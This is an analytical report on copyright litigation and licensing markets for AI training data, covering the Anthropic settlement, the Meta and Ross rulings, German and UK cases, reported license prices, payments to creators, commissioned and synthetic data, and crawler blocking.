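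The court had cleared the training, so Anthropic's remaining legal risk was its library of pirated books. In July 2025 Alsup allowed the authors to sue on behalf of everyone whose books Anthropic had taken from two of the pirate sites. US law lets an owner who registered a work in time claim damages of $750 to $30,000 per work without proving a loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The list of works in the case eventually reached 482,460, so Anthropic would have owed about $362 million at the lowest rate and about $72 billion at the highest.

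The company settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees. That is about four times the legal minimum and 2 percent of the maximum. Most of the seven million files brought no payment, because many were duplicates and the class included only books that had a standard identifying number and a copyright registered in time. Authors who never registered, including many outside the United States, got nothing.

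Alsup at first balked at the deal, wanting a final list of works and a clear procedure for claims, and gave preliminary approval on September 25, 2025. Final approval followed in July 2026. The agreement spreads the money over four payments:

| Payment | Due |
|---|---|
| $300 million | Days after preliminary approval |
| $300 million | Days after final approval |
| $450 million plus interest | Within 12 months of preliminary approval |
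| $450 million plus interest | Within 24 months of preliminary approval |

The last payment is due in September 2027. The total is less than 12 days of Anthropic's sales at the rate it reported in May 2026.

Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files. It got a release only for past copying, not a license for future training, and owners can still sue over what Claude produces. According to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026), later lawsuits already cite the amount per work as a benchmark for damages. That amount is a reasonable benchmark for pirated books with registered copyrights, but it is poor evidence of what a training license is worth because Alsup had already held that training needs no license.

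### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's order, another judge in the same district ruled on similar facts. Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books (666 copies, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site). Judge Chhabria (2025), in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, found the use "highly transformative" and ruled for Meta. Chauvet and Lam (2025), in *Second District Court Finds Fair Use in Evaluating Use of Copyrighted Works*, explain that after this finding the plaintiffs had to win decisively on the fourth fair use factor.

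The plaintiffs claimed two kinds of harm. The first was that Llama could reproduce their books, but even prompts designed to extract text produced no more than about 50 words from any of them. The second was the loss of license fees, which Chhabria refused to count. He was much more interested in a third kind, market dilution. A model trained on novels can help people produce new novels far faster than human authors can write them, and these can take sales from existing books without copying a line. Chhabria wrote that generative AI could "flood the market" with such material. Publishers Weekly reported that he thought this might have little effect on the sales of well-known writers but might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed.

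He also rejected the comparison with teaching schoolchildren to write, because a model lets one person generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity.

Meta won anyway because the authors had hardly argued market dilution. They left it out of their complaint and their own motion, even though Chhabria kept raising it at the hearing, according to the Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025). Meta's expert found that Llama 3's release had no discernible effect on sales of their books. Barry Sookman (2025), a Canadian copyright lawyer, quotes the judge as saying that the authors presented "no meaningful evidence on market dilution at all". Chhabria thought that with such evidence they might have reached a jury or even won outright. He expected that plaintiffs with better evidence would often win, but that prediction does not bind other judges.

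The Authors Guild (2025), which represents writers and is itself suing OpenAI, said that Meta had won only on technical grounds. That is partly right, because the dilution theory was untested, but Chhabria rejected the other two theories, one on the evidence and one on the law.

Proving dilution would be difficult. Chhabria framed it as a comparison between a world where developers can copy the plaintiffs' books and one where they cannot. If only the thirteen plaintiffs' books are excluded, the two worlds are nearly identical, since a model trained on everyone else's novels would write about as well. Leaving out one of the ten archives likewise makes almost no difference. A judge who follows the Supreme Court's instruction to consider widespread copying can avoid this problem by comparing a world where developers copy all novels with one where they copy none. The loss to authors may then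 be large. The evidence would have to cover a whole genre, which suits a class action or a large publisher better than a single writer.

The judgment applies only to the thirteen authors. A second decision, on June 27, dismissed their claim that Meta had stripped copyright notices from the books, because that claim depended on the copying being illegal. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) pointed out that the two California judges also differ on piracy. Alsup treated building the library as a separate use, while Chhabria treated the downloads as a step toward training and judged them by that purpose. Chhabria left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated files with others while downloading them, as file-sharing software usually does.

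### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Ross Intelligence sold a search engine for lawyers. Users asked a question in plain language, and it returned relevant passages from about ten million court opinions, which are free for anyone to copy. It competed with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in each opinion, and link each headnote to the passage it summarizes.

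Ross needed examples of questions with good and bad answers to train its software, so it hired a contractor, LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages that the writers graded great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers made many of the questions out of Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" answer was usually the passage that Westlaw had linked to that headnote. Ross therefore benefited from the Westlaw editors' matching as well as their wording. An expert for Ross identified 2,830 headnotes that the questions closely resembled. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 of them.

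In 2023 Bibas left the question of market harm to a jury, but in February 2025 he changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters. According to the law firm Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), he found that Ross had not produced enough evidence to show either that it wasn't developing a market substitute or that no market for training data could exist. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, affirmed his decision on September 29, 2026.

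In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She found the headnotes original enough for copyright because editors had chosen which points mattered and how to put them. Ross lost on fair use, mainly on the first and fourth factors.

Ross's best argument was that its customers never saw a headnote, since it used the headnotes only in training and its product returned only public opinions. Montgomery-Reeves looked at the product's purpose. Westlaw used the headnotes to help people find law, and Ross used them to build a tool for the same purpose, so she found the use "minimally transformative, at best". *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account, also quotes her answer to the argument that earlier cases had let software companies copy code to make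 programs work together. She wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying", because those companies had no other way to do it, while Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions.

Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, set its prices "in line with" Westlaw's, and won over some law firms. This direct substitution would probably have been enough to settle the fourth factor, market harm. The court also found harm to the market for training data. Mills quotes it as finding that the market for licensing headnotes to train AI was "rapidly developing". Thomson Reuters had not yet sold such licenses to others, but the court did not think this ruled out such a market. Thomson Reuters was already training its own search product, WestSearch Plus, on the headnotes.

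The Third Circuit's ruling is narrower than the rule in Mills's headline, that fair use fails wherever a licensing market exists. The court also never heard Bartz, although Mills reports that it affirmed the ruling in that case. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system "was not a generative AI" and created no new expression. The Ross case is not over, because the appeal covered only part of the lawsuit.

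Both sides nevertheless expect the *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* decision to influence other AI cases. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) argues this for the Copyright Alliance. The Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use and says the court misapplied *merger*, the doctrine that nobody can own the wording of an idea if there are only a few ways to express it. The Authors Alliance represents writers who want their work to circulate widely, so not all authors' groups side with the Copyright Alliance. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expected the reasoning to be tested in pending AI cases almost immediately.

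The practice of looking past training to the product is the part most likely to carry over. It would hurt a developer whose chatbot answers questions about today's news, because newspapers do that too. It would hurt much less in a novelist's suit if most people use the chatbot to write code and emails. The remark about ease also puts developers in an awkward position. Kandpal and colleagues trained models on openly licensed text, and their results suggest that a company can get fairly far without protected work. A developer who stresses this in negotiations to keep the price down gives plaintiffs the argument that the copying was merely convenient.

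The Third Circuit's ruling binds federal courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. But rights holders can usually sue a company where it is incorporated, and many technology companies are incorporated in Delaware. Those companies can ask for a transfer to California, where the two 2025 rulings were issued and where courts can consider the Third Circuit's view but don't have to follow it.

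### Is a lost license fee a harm?

The three decisions differ mainly in what they count as harm.

| Kind of harm | Bartz | Kadrey | Ross |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product that replaces the work | Not alleged | Not shown | Shown |
| Lost fees for training licenses | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
| A flood of competing works | Does not count | Counts, but no evidence | Did not arise |

Counting lost license fees would help content owners most, because they would need no evidence about sales. The objection is that this reasoning is circular. A developer that trains without a license deprives the owner of a fee only if the owner had a right to charge one, and the fair use case is supposed to decide whether the owner has that right.

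Counting lost training fees as market harm is circular. If a judge assumes that training needs a license, the owner has lost a fee, the fourth fair use factor goes against the developer, and the judge concludes that training probably needs a license. If the judge assumes that it doesn't, the owner has lost nothing and the conclusion is the reverse. The size of the fee has no bearing on which assumption is right. The same reasoning would apply to a parodist who could have paid for permission, so fair use would protect hardly anyone. Alsup and Chhabria both accepted this objection. A third California judge, Eumi Lee, took a similar line in March 2025, when she refused music publishers a preliminary injunction against Anthropic over song lyrics. In her view, they were asking her to define a market for training licenses before anyone had settled whether training needs one.

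Counting lost license fees as market harm can be circular, because a copyright owner is owed those fees only if the use requires a license. *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994) partially answered this objection. In that case, a New York appeals court ruled against an oil company whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. The judges acknowledged the circularity and counted only harm to "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets". Publishers already sold permission to photocopy through a clearinghouse, so such a market existed. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, 15 law professors supporting Thomson Reuters addressed the objection in part of their *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025). Writers' groups in the AI Coalition for Data Integrity told the court that a licensing market for training data was already established.

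Licensing deals are weaker evidence of an owner's rights than they seem. A developer may buy a license because it thinks the law requires one, or because a license costs less than a lawsuit. In the earlier lawsuit example, a developer with a 60 percent chance of winning would pay up to 1,400 to stay out of court. Such payments reflect doubt about the law. A judge who treated them as proof of the owner's rights would turn that doubt into a rule and let plaintiffs use one developer's licenses as evidence against another.

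The reply is stronger when something other than the fee shows that the market belongs to the owner. In Ross, the company used the headnotes for the same purpose as Westlaw did, and Thomson Reuters was already training its own AI on them. Neither fact depends on an assumption about who may charge for training. This also makes the decisions less contradictory than the table suggests. Chhabria ignored lost fees because the use was transformative, while the Third Circuit found that Ross's use barely was. The first factor therefore strongly influences whether lost fees count under the fourth. A newspaper that sells its own AI search of its archive could use the reasoning in Ross against a developer whose chatbot answers news questions, but a novelist without a comparable product would have more trouble.

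In a May 2025 report that does not bind judges, the US Copyright Office took a position closer to the owners'. It endorsed the dilution theory and said that lost licensing opportunities should count against fair use where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop.

### US cases still open

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and attached about a hundred examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the model to produce these results. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan let the main infringement claims proceed, and he now handles the case together with suits by other newspapers and by authors. In January 2026 he upheld an order that OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations. The newspapers could use these logs to show how often people use ChatGPT in place of a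 newspaper, evidence that the plaintiffs in Kadrey lacked.

Universal, Concord and another music publisher sued Anthropic over song lyrics in 2023, and Lee refused the preliminary order in that case. In January 2026 Universal and Concord joined a second suit, over the alleged piracy of more than 20,000 songs, and asked for more than $3 billion. It uses the approach that worked in Bartz, where the claim about how Anthropic got its copies was worth far more than the claim about training. Record labels sued the music generators Suno and Udio over recordings in June 2024, and some of them later settled. In film, Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. The studios object to pictures of characters such as Darth Vader. The circularity objection has little force against them because they have licensed characters for toys and posters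 for decades.

According to Mills, the cases that will test generative AI directly were still pending in late October 2026. News agencies, authors and labels have filed dozens of suits, and Ross was the first AI training dispute heard by any US appeals court, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Canadian publishers added a suit against Anthropic on October 19, which also alleges that the company got around technical barriers on their sites.

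### Germany and the United Kingdom

European courts ask whether the developer made a copy, as the statute defines it, and whether a specific exception covers that copy, rather than applying fair use. This leads them to ask whether a trained model is itself a copy of the works in its training data, a question US judges have mostly avoided.

In Germany, GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT gave out large parts of the lyrics in response to simple prompts. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that the lyrics were present in the models' parameters and that this counted as reproduction. German law has an exception for automated analysis of text and data, but the court thought it covered only the copying needed to prepare training material, not a model that retains the works.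 The court also held OpenAI, not the user, responsible for the output. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

A UK court had reached the opposite result a week earlier. Getty Images, a picture agency, had sued Stability AI for training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty photographs. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that any training took place in the UK. It also dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. Getty still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument on November 4, 2025, because Stable Diffusion does not store the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark point about outputs that carried its watermark. In December the judge gave it permission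 to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

The courts disagreed partly because they had different evidence. The Munich court saw lyrics that OpenAI's model had produced, while nobody showed the London court that Stable Diffusion contained particular pictures. Models tend to memorize text that appears many times in their training data, as popular lyrics do. The German theory that the model itself is a copy therefore helps owners of famous, much-copied works most, and obscure authors may gain little from it. It gives owners of famous works a stronger claim than one based on outputs, because OpenAI could not comply just by filtering answers and would have to license the lyrics or train a model that does not retain them. The UK ruling, as long as it stands, lets a developer train in a country with looser rules and sell the result in Britain.

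### What the rulings do to each side's outside option

Owners of books that a developer pirated in the past are now in a much stronger position. Suppose the defense in the lawsuit example, with damages of 3,000 and legal costs of 200 a side, now has only a 10 percent chance of winning. The owner expects to gain 0.9 × 3,000 − 200 = 2,500 from a lawsuit, and the developer expects to lose 2,900. A settlement halfway between these amounts would be 2,700, a little less than Anthropic paid. This applies only to owners who registered in time and can sue as a group. The rest would have to prove their actual losses, which for most books would not cover a lawyer's fees.

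The California rulings favor a developer that bought the books and scanned them. If the developer has an 80 percent chance of winning, the owner expects to gain 400 from a lawsuit and the developer expects to lose 800, which puts the license price midway, at 600. Few authors would spend 200 up front for a one-in-five chance of 3,000, so the developer risks little by training without a license. Better evidence of market dilution could change those odds, and a group of owners is more likely to pay for it than a single author.

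The appeals court ruling in Ross has most helped owners whose own products compete with the developer's, because they can now cite it when they threaten to sue. But the cost of alternatives still limits what they can charge. Ross could have had its questions written from ten million free court opinions, and the cost of doing so would have capped the price of a headnote license.

A content owner can get more money from a large developer, but small developers have more to fear from a lawsuit. Ross closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, five years before the appeals court ruled, while Anthropic could afford its settlement.

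## What content owners have sold, and for how much

Developers were buying licenses well before any US court ruled on training. In July 2023 OpenAI agreed to pay the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, for permission to train on its archive going back to 1985. The same week OpenAI signed a six-year agreement covering Shutterstock's pictures, videos and music. Press Gazette, a British trade magazine for journalists, keeps a running list of deals with news publishers. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 deals for all kinds of content, including 26 for news, 16 for images, 15 for academic work and 14 for users' posts on websites. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 73.

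Only 16 of the 73 deals have a public price, and those add up to $677.3 million. In early 2026, OpenAI took in about three times that much every month. The true licensing total is higher, because private contracts are missing and Jia and colleagues used the low end of every reported range. They propose a new marketplace that would pay creators more, and a small total supports their argument.

### What a license covers

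Content owners sell two kinds of permission. A *training license* lets a developer use content to build a model. A *retrieval license*, also called grounding or display, lets the developer fetch, quote or summarize content when the model answers a question. Many contracts include both. Axel Springer, the German publisher that owns Bild and Politico, let OpenAI train on its articles and summarize them in ChatGPT, including paywalled ones. Le Monde's 2025 deal with Perplexity, an AI search company, lets Perplexity use its content in answers but not for training.

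The contracts run for two to six years. AP's first deal with OpenAI lasted two years, and News Corp's deals with Meta and OpenAI last three and five years respectively. Most of the money comes from fixed fees. An executive at People Inc., the magazine publisher formerly called Dotdash Meredith, described its contract with Meta as a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal" (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). Jia and colleagues found no sign that the big news licenses pay more if a developer uses the content more, trains a second model on it or earns more from it.

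Some contracts tie payment to use. People Inc.'s earlier deal with OpenAI has a fixed part and a variable part, and Amazon pays Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express in Britain, according to how much of Reach's content it uses. A usage fee is better for the publisher than a flat fee if the chatbot becomes popular, but worse if hardly anyone asks it about the news. The publisher also has to trust the developer's count.

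News Corp took part of its OpenAI payment in credits for using OpenAI's models. If OpenAI normally sells access at a markup, a dollar of credit costs it less than a dollar of cash, so the deal's reported value overstates its cost to OpenAI. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) adds that credits tie the publisher to the developer, because switching becomes expensive once the publisher has built its own tools on the developer's models.

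Most licenses are not exclusive, so an owner can license the same archive to several developers. The Guardian has deals with OpenAI and Google. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list News Corp's 2024 contract with OpenAI as exclusive, but News Corp also sold a license to Meta two years later. An owner's income from AI therefore depends on how many developers are willing to pay and how much each one pays.

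### Reported prices

The table lists the deals with the best-known sums, along with two where the payment is secret or in dispute.

| Owner and buyer | What the buyer gets | Reported sum | Where the sum comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp, OpenAI | Training and display | Over $250 million in five years, partly credits | Press report |
| News Corp, Meta | Use in Meta's AI products | Up to $50 million a year for three years | Press report |
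| Reddit, Google | Live feed of posts for search and training | About $60 million a year | Press report |
| New York Times, Amazon | Summaries, excerpts and training | $20–25 million a year | Press report |
| People Inc., OpenAI | Training and display | At least $16 million a year | Press report |
| Times of India, OpenAI | News content | About $5 million a year | Press estimate |
| Indian Express, OpenAI | News content | About $3 million a year | Press estimate |
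| Mediahuis, Google | In dispute | €40 million | Internal document |
| Condé Nast, Meta | Magazine content | Not public | None |
| HarperCollins, Microsoft | Nonfiction books for training | $5,000 per title | Authors Guild |
| Informa, Microsoft | Academic content and data | Over $10 million at first, then three annual payments | Company statement |
| Wiley, several buyers | Scientific content | $23 million, possibly from several deals | Company filing |
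| Shutterstock, several buyers | Pictures and video for training | $25–30 million per deal | Press report |

Informa and Wiley are the only owners in the table that disclosed their own figures. Reddit disclosed a total of $203 million for all its licenses. This was the value of the contracts, not cash received, although Jia and colleagues write that Reddit had "banked" it by early 2024. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported both News Corp sums.

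News Corp's deal is far from typical. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering news organizations between $1 million and $5 million a year, and its deals with the Indian Express and the Times of India both fall in that range. The Indian Express, which had joined a copyright case against OpenAI in New Delhi in January 2025, got a smaller fee than the Times of India, which had stayed out of the case. Suing may still have helped the Indian Express, since it might otherwise have got nothing.

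Even News Corp gets at most about 1.1 percent of its revenue from its AI licenses. OpenAI and Meta together pay it up to about $100 million a year, and AdNews' *News Corp posts record results as its pursues 'pilferers'* (2026) reported revenue of $9.03 billion for the year to June. But licensing an existing archive costs almost nothing. Rob Kelly, a podcast host who once ran a magazine company's licensing business and has logged 99 AI deals, calls the income "gravy" in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). The two licenses bring in up to $25 million a quarter, which is about 6 percent of the $423 million of profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization that News Corp reported for the quarter to June.

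At its early 2026 rate, $50 million a year is roughly 0.2 percent of OpenAI's revenue. That share is closer to what the ten archives got when each bargained alone than to their combined Shapley value of 18 percent. The comparison is loose because the archives' shares were of what was left after costs, and OpenAI's costs are very large.

In November 2024, Microsoft agreed to pay HarperCollins $5,000 per title. Seven months later, Judge Alsup ruled that scanning purchased books was fair use. If developers can legally buy and scan books, $5,000 looks high. At that price, the 482,460 works in the Anthropic settlement would have cost $2.4 billion. Developers who trust the ruling now have little reason to pay so much for books, except to avoid an appeal or to get clean files.

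### The disputed Google money

Google reportedly agreed to pay the Belgian newspaper group Mediahuis €40 million, though the figure is uncertain. *Mediahuis ontving via geheime deal 40 miljoen euro van Google* (Cochez, 2026), published on November 17, 2026, cites an internal policy document for the agreement and describes the money as compensation for copyright infringement by AI bots. It also notes that Mediahuis's chief executive had recently given the opposite impression while asking for more government support against Google.

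Mediahuis answered that the €40 million covers only Google News Showcase, a free news service for which Google has paid publishers since 2020. Cochez (2026), in *Mediahuis doet waarheid over deal met Google geweld aan*, replied that this contradicts the document. If Cochez is right, the payment is one of the larger known ones for AI use of news in Europe, but if it covers only Showcase, it is no guide to AI prices.

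Google's other deals are similarly vague. When it announced its first AI agreements with a group of publishers in December 2025, it called them a commercial partnership program and did not use the word licensing. *Reach signs Google AI partnership for UK and Irish news content* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Reach's October 2026 agreement gives Google "enhanced content rights" and supports AI experiments. *CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google* (Katz, 2026) reports that CNN signed a multi-year deal the same month, under which Google pays for expanded use of CNN's journalism. Google may avoid the word for legal reasons, since owners who sue over lost fees can use each contract labeled a license as evidence.

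### From training to retrieval

In 2024 the vast majority of announced deals included training, by Kelly's count. By September 2026 training was the main emphasis in only 40 to 50 percent, and retrieval was catching up. The real shift may be smaller than these figures suggest, because a contract can include training without emphasizing it. Recent announcements also suggest a shift toward retrieval, since most of Meta's and Google's deals are about putting current articles into an assistant's answers.

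AP's contracts have changed in the same way. In 2023 it sold OpenAI its archive for training, in January 2025 it agreed to supply Google's Gemini app with a real-time information feed, and in November 2026 it sold Anthropic data for a single night.

That last deal was the first time Anthropic had paid a digital news publisher for content, according to an Adweek report summarized in Ehsan (2026), *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*. The companies signed just before the US midterm elections on November 3, and on election night Claude gave users up-to-date figures credited to AP. Neither company disclosed the price or the length of the deal. Accounts of the Adweek report differ on what AP supplied. Ehsan describes it as polling data and found no sign that it included race calls, results or the archive, while *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026), from the Chinese technology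 news site IT之家, describes live election results.

Anthropic had long maintained that fair use covered its use of publishers' content, and as late as August, media executives said it had no plans to license it. Publishers responded by blocking its crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. IT之家 reported that without fresh articles, Claude was very limited on time-sensitive questions. The legal threat against Anthropic had barely changed, but the company lacked information that did not exist when it trained its models, and publishers could withhold that information.

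Owners lose most of their bargaining power over an archive once a developer has a copy, because they cannot take back what a model has learned and the developer can train new models on the old copy. The California rulings by Alsup and Chhabria also reduced the threat of a lawsuit. When AP sold its archive in 2023, one professor told the agency that the deal would give OpenAI a kind of insurance, because OpenAI would still have trusted text if it lost a case and had to delete other training data. The rulings made that insurance less valuable. The Third Circuit's decision against Ross in September 2026 may make it more valuable again, mainly for developers whose products compete with the content they trained on.

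An owner who sells a feed can refuse to renew it, and the developer then can't answer questions about what happened this week. The reasoning in Ross also makes answering questions about the news legally riskier than training.

This kind of scarcity does not last long. Nobody owns an election result, and thousands of websites have it by the next morning. When CNN sued Perplexity in May 2026, Perplexity replied, "You can't copyright facts." AP can charge for being fast, reliable and easy for a program to read, which matters most on election nights and during wars or earthquakes. A newspaper that mostly repeats AP stories has much less to sell, because a developer can find the same text on many other sites.

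Content that helps people buy things is also gaining value. Meta is adding shopping to its personal assistant, Muse, and David Buttle, a consultant to publishers, told Davies that Condé Nast's product and lifestyle journalism could support such features. A former chief executive disclosed the deal at an internal meeting of about 5,000 people, but its price is not public. Yelp, a local business review site, has a contract with OpenAI that puts a quote-request button inside the answer, so a question about plumbers can bring Yelp a customer. Kelly expects the *New York Times* to settle with OpenAI on similar terms and sell subscriptions, games and recipes inside ChatGPT.

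Owners of data that was never on the open web can still charge developers to train on it. Tempus, a medical data company, sold access to anonymized patient and genetic records for $200 million over three years, or about $67 million a year, which is more than Google pays Reddit. Freepik got 2 to 4 cents per picture for about 200 million stock images. Many companies can supply similar pictures, but developers can't get hospital records by buying and scanning copies, as they can with books.

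Kelly does not think training deals are over. He argues that people record more of the world every year, through phones and cameras in public places, and that developers have not run out of material. Amazon's May 2025 contract with the *New York Times* covers training as well as summaries. Reddit's deal with Google also covers both, and Reddit may be the clearest example of an archive that keeps its price, because users add to it every day.

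### Who gets nothing

OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest, according to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford University. The pattern is loose, since OpenAI now has two partners in India and many in the United States. It still makes sense for a buyer, because a country's second newspaper covers most of the same events as the first and so adds little to a chatbot's answers.

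The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Lawsuit or License?* (2025) concludes that the vast majority of smaller publishers can't afford to negotiate or to sue. Ehsan reports that the *New York Times* booked $4 million in AI litigation costs, which its fee from Amazon more than covers. A local paper has no such fee. Kelly thinks medium-sized publishers are in the worst position, because large ones have lawyers and many small ones mainly want people to discover them. Even Future, a larger publisher, said its OpenAI payment was "not financially material".

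In early 2024 Google reportedly paid a handful of small independent publishers a five-figure sum a year to test an AI tool, on condition that they produced a set number of stories with it. Other small publishers hope to sell through collective schemes. One of these, the Internet Licensing Collective, signed Yahoo as its first licensee in November 2026 (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*).

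Individual authors rarely get an offer, even though obscure books were the hardest to replace in Jia and Nagaraj's test. A developer would have to find each author, check who owns the rights and agree on terms, for a book whose effect on the whole model is too small to measure. Dealing with a publisher that controls thousands of titles makes more sense. In Teece's terms, the publisher's collection of rights is a complementary asset, which lets the publisher get a price that its authors could not get separately.

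### What reaches writers

Few license contracts have public terms for sharing the money with the people who made the content. Jia and colleagues found a share for creators in six of their 73 deals, and a dollar amount for only one of the six, $2,500. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that seven of their 24 major deals pay the original creators. That proportion is higher partly because their list includes the Anthropic settlement and a company that hires experts to write new material, neither of which is a license for existing work. Some of the deals that do not pay creators have no separate creators to pay, such as those of a satellite company that sells its own images.

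Three arrangements show the range:

- HarperCollins splits the $5,000 per title equally, so the author gets $2,500.
- Le Monde gives its journalists 25 percent of its AI licensing revenue, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute to union pressure. Since the newspaper has not disclosed the total, outsiders cannot tell what that is worth per person.
- Reddit gives its users nothing.

Reddit's critics treat its licensing of users' posts as plain extraction, but users did get a free website and agreed to terms that allowed the licensing. However, most of them accepted those terms before anyone was paying large sums for training data, so they could not have known what they were giving up. Jia and colleagues, who see value in trading data for services, suggest making the market price of data visible so that people can judge the exchange.

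Staff journalists receive a salary, and their employer usually owns the copyright, so their claim to a share of licensing revenue is a matter for wage negotiations. Le Monde's unions treated it that way. Journals generally pay academics nothing for an article, and many academics sign over the rights when they publish. Wiley's $23 million therefore comes largely from work that universities and public funders had already paid for.

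### Paying people to write new data

Developers also pay for new material made for them. Mercor, a company that connects AI labs with specialists such as doctors and lawyers, was taking in about $450 million a year in September 2025. That figure is a projection from recent sales and includes the fees Mercor passes on to the specialists. It still suggests that developers spend more on new data from one supplier than on the archives of News Corp, Reddit, the *New York Times* and People Inc., which together receive around $200 million a year from the deals in the table.

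Mercor's customers can commission examples of exactly the tasks a model gets wrong. Developers first train a model on huge quantities of text, then improve it with a much smaller set of carefully chosen examples. Quality matters most in this second stage, and prices are higher. A medical question with a worked answer from a cardiologist can help more than another thousand pages of health news. By commissioning data, the developer also avoids copyright trouble and doesn't have to share the data with competitors, whereas a newspaper can sell its archive to all of them.

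The cost of commissioning new material limits what the owner of a similar archive can charge. Chegg, a homework-help company, earned $11 million from AI licenses in the first half of 2025 for a library of questions that experts had already answered. A developer that finds Chegg's price too high can hire its own experts and ask them for harder questions. Ross had the same option with Westlaw's headnotes. Novelists face less of this competition, since few developers would commission a novel, but they also have fewer buyers.

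Experts are the creators most certain to get paid, but they receive an hourly rate, to which the platform adds its own charge, and have no stake in the model's later earnings. The companies that organize the work can do much better. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent stake in Scale AI, which manages large numbers of people who label and check data. The investment isn't comparable with a license fee, but it is about 21 times the total of all disclosed license payments in the count by Jia and colleagues.

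### Synthetic data

*Synthetic data* is training material that a model produces. A developer might have a model attempt a math problem a hundred times, keep the solutions that a program confirms are right, and train the next model on them. The cost is mostly computing power, and it is hard to compare with license fees because it is part of a developer's total spending on chips and data centers.

Synthetic data works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and software. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think it can replace real-world data only in part, since it misses unusual cases and new fields. Jia and colleagues point to model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output can get worse over successive rounds. Producing synthetic data also requires good human examples to start from and people who can filter the results. It can't supply recent facts, such as who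 won yesterday's election, so it competes with archives much more than with news feeds.

Synthetic data also makes it harder for content owners to prove their contribution. If a model trained on a thousand textbooks writes exercises for the next model, the exercises carry no record of which textbooks the first model learned from. Calculating a royalty based on the Shapley value would require tracing each owner's influence through every generation of models, which Jia and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

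## Blocking, collective licensing and payment by law

Most content owners will never get an offer like News Corp's, and new offers may be getting rarer. Pachal (2026) reports in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* that one publishing executive said talks with AI companies have all but stopped, but Reach, CNN and AP all announced deals in October and November 2026. Owners without an offer can block crawlers from their sites, sell jointly with other owners, or ask legislators to make developers pay. Blocking and joint selling aim to make content a bottleneck. A payment set by law usually replaces the owner's right to refuse with a fee.

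### Keeping crawlers out

A website's robots.txt file lists which crawlers may visit which pages. The convention dates from the early days of search engines, and publishers now also use it to name AI crawlers they want to keep out. The file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it. TollBit, a company that charges bots for access on publishers' behalf, counted about 13 percent of AI bots' requests in the second quarter of 2025 as violations of robots.txt, up from about 3 percent two quarters earlier. TollBit has a commercial interest in a high count, but the count could also be too low, since bots that pose as ordinary readers are hard to spot.

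A crawler that obeys robots.txt may still find the same text elsewhere, because the instruction applies to a location on the web and is lost when someone copies the content (Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse, 2025, *Content ARCs*). This is why Fan and colleagues still found *New York Times* text in their data after removing the newspaper's own site. A photographer can write the instruction into the picture file, but many social platforms strip such data. A registry could instead recognize a picture by its fingerprint, a short code computed from the image itself. The method in the international standard uses 64-bit codes, so among 5 billion pictures there is about a 50 percent chance that two different ones share a code.

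Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets publishers state a price as well as a refusal, in a form that crawlers can read. RSL Collective (2025), the nonprofit behind it, published version 1.0 in December 2025 and said more than 1,500 organizations supported it. The standard also covers encryption for non-public material, such as paywalled articles. Like robots.txt, RSL cannot stop a crawler from ignoring the terms and taking an open page.

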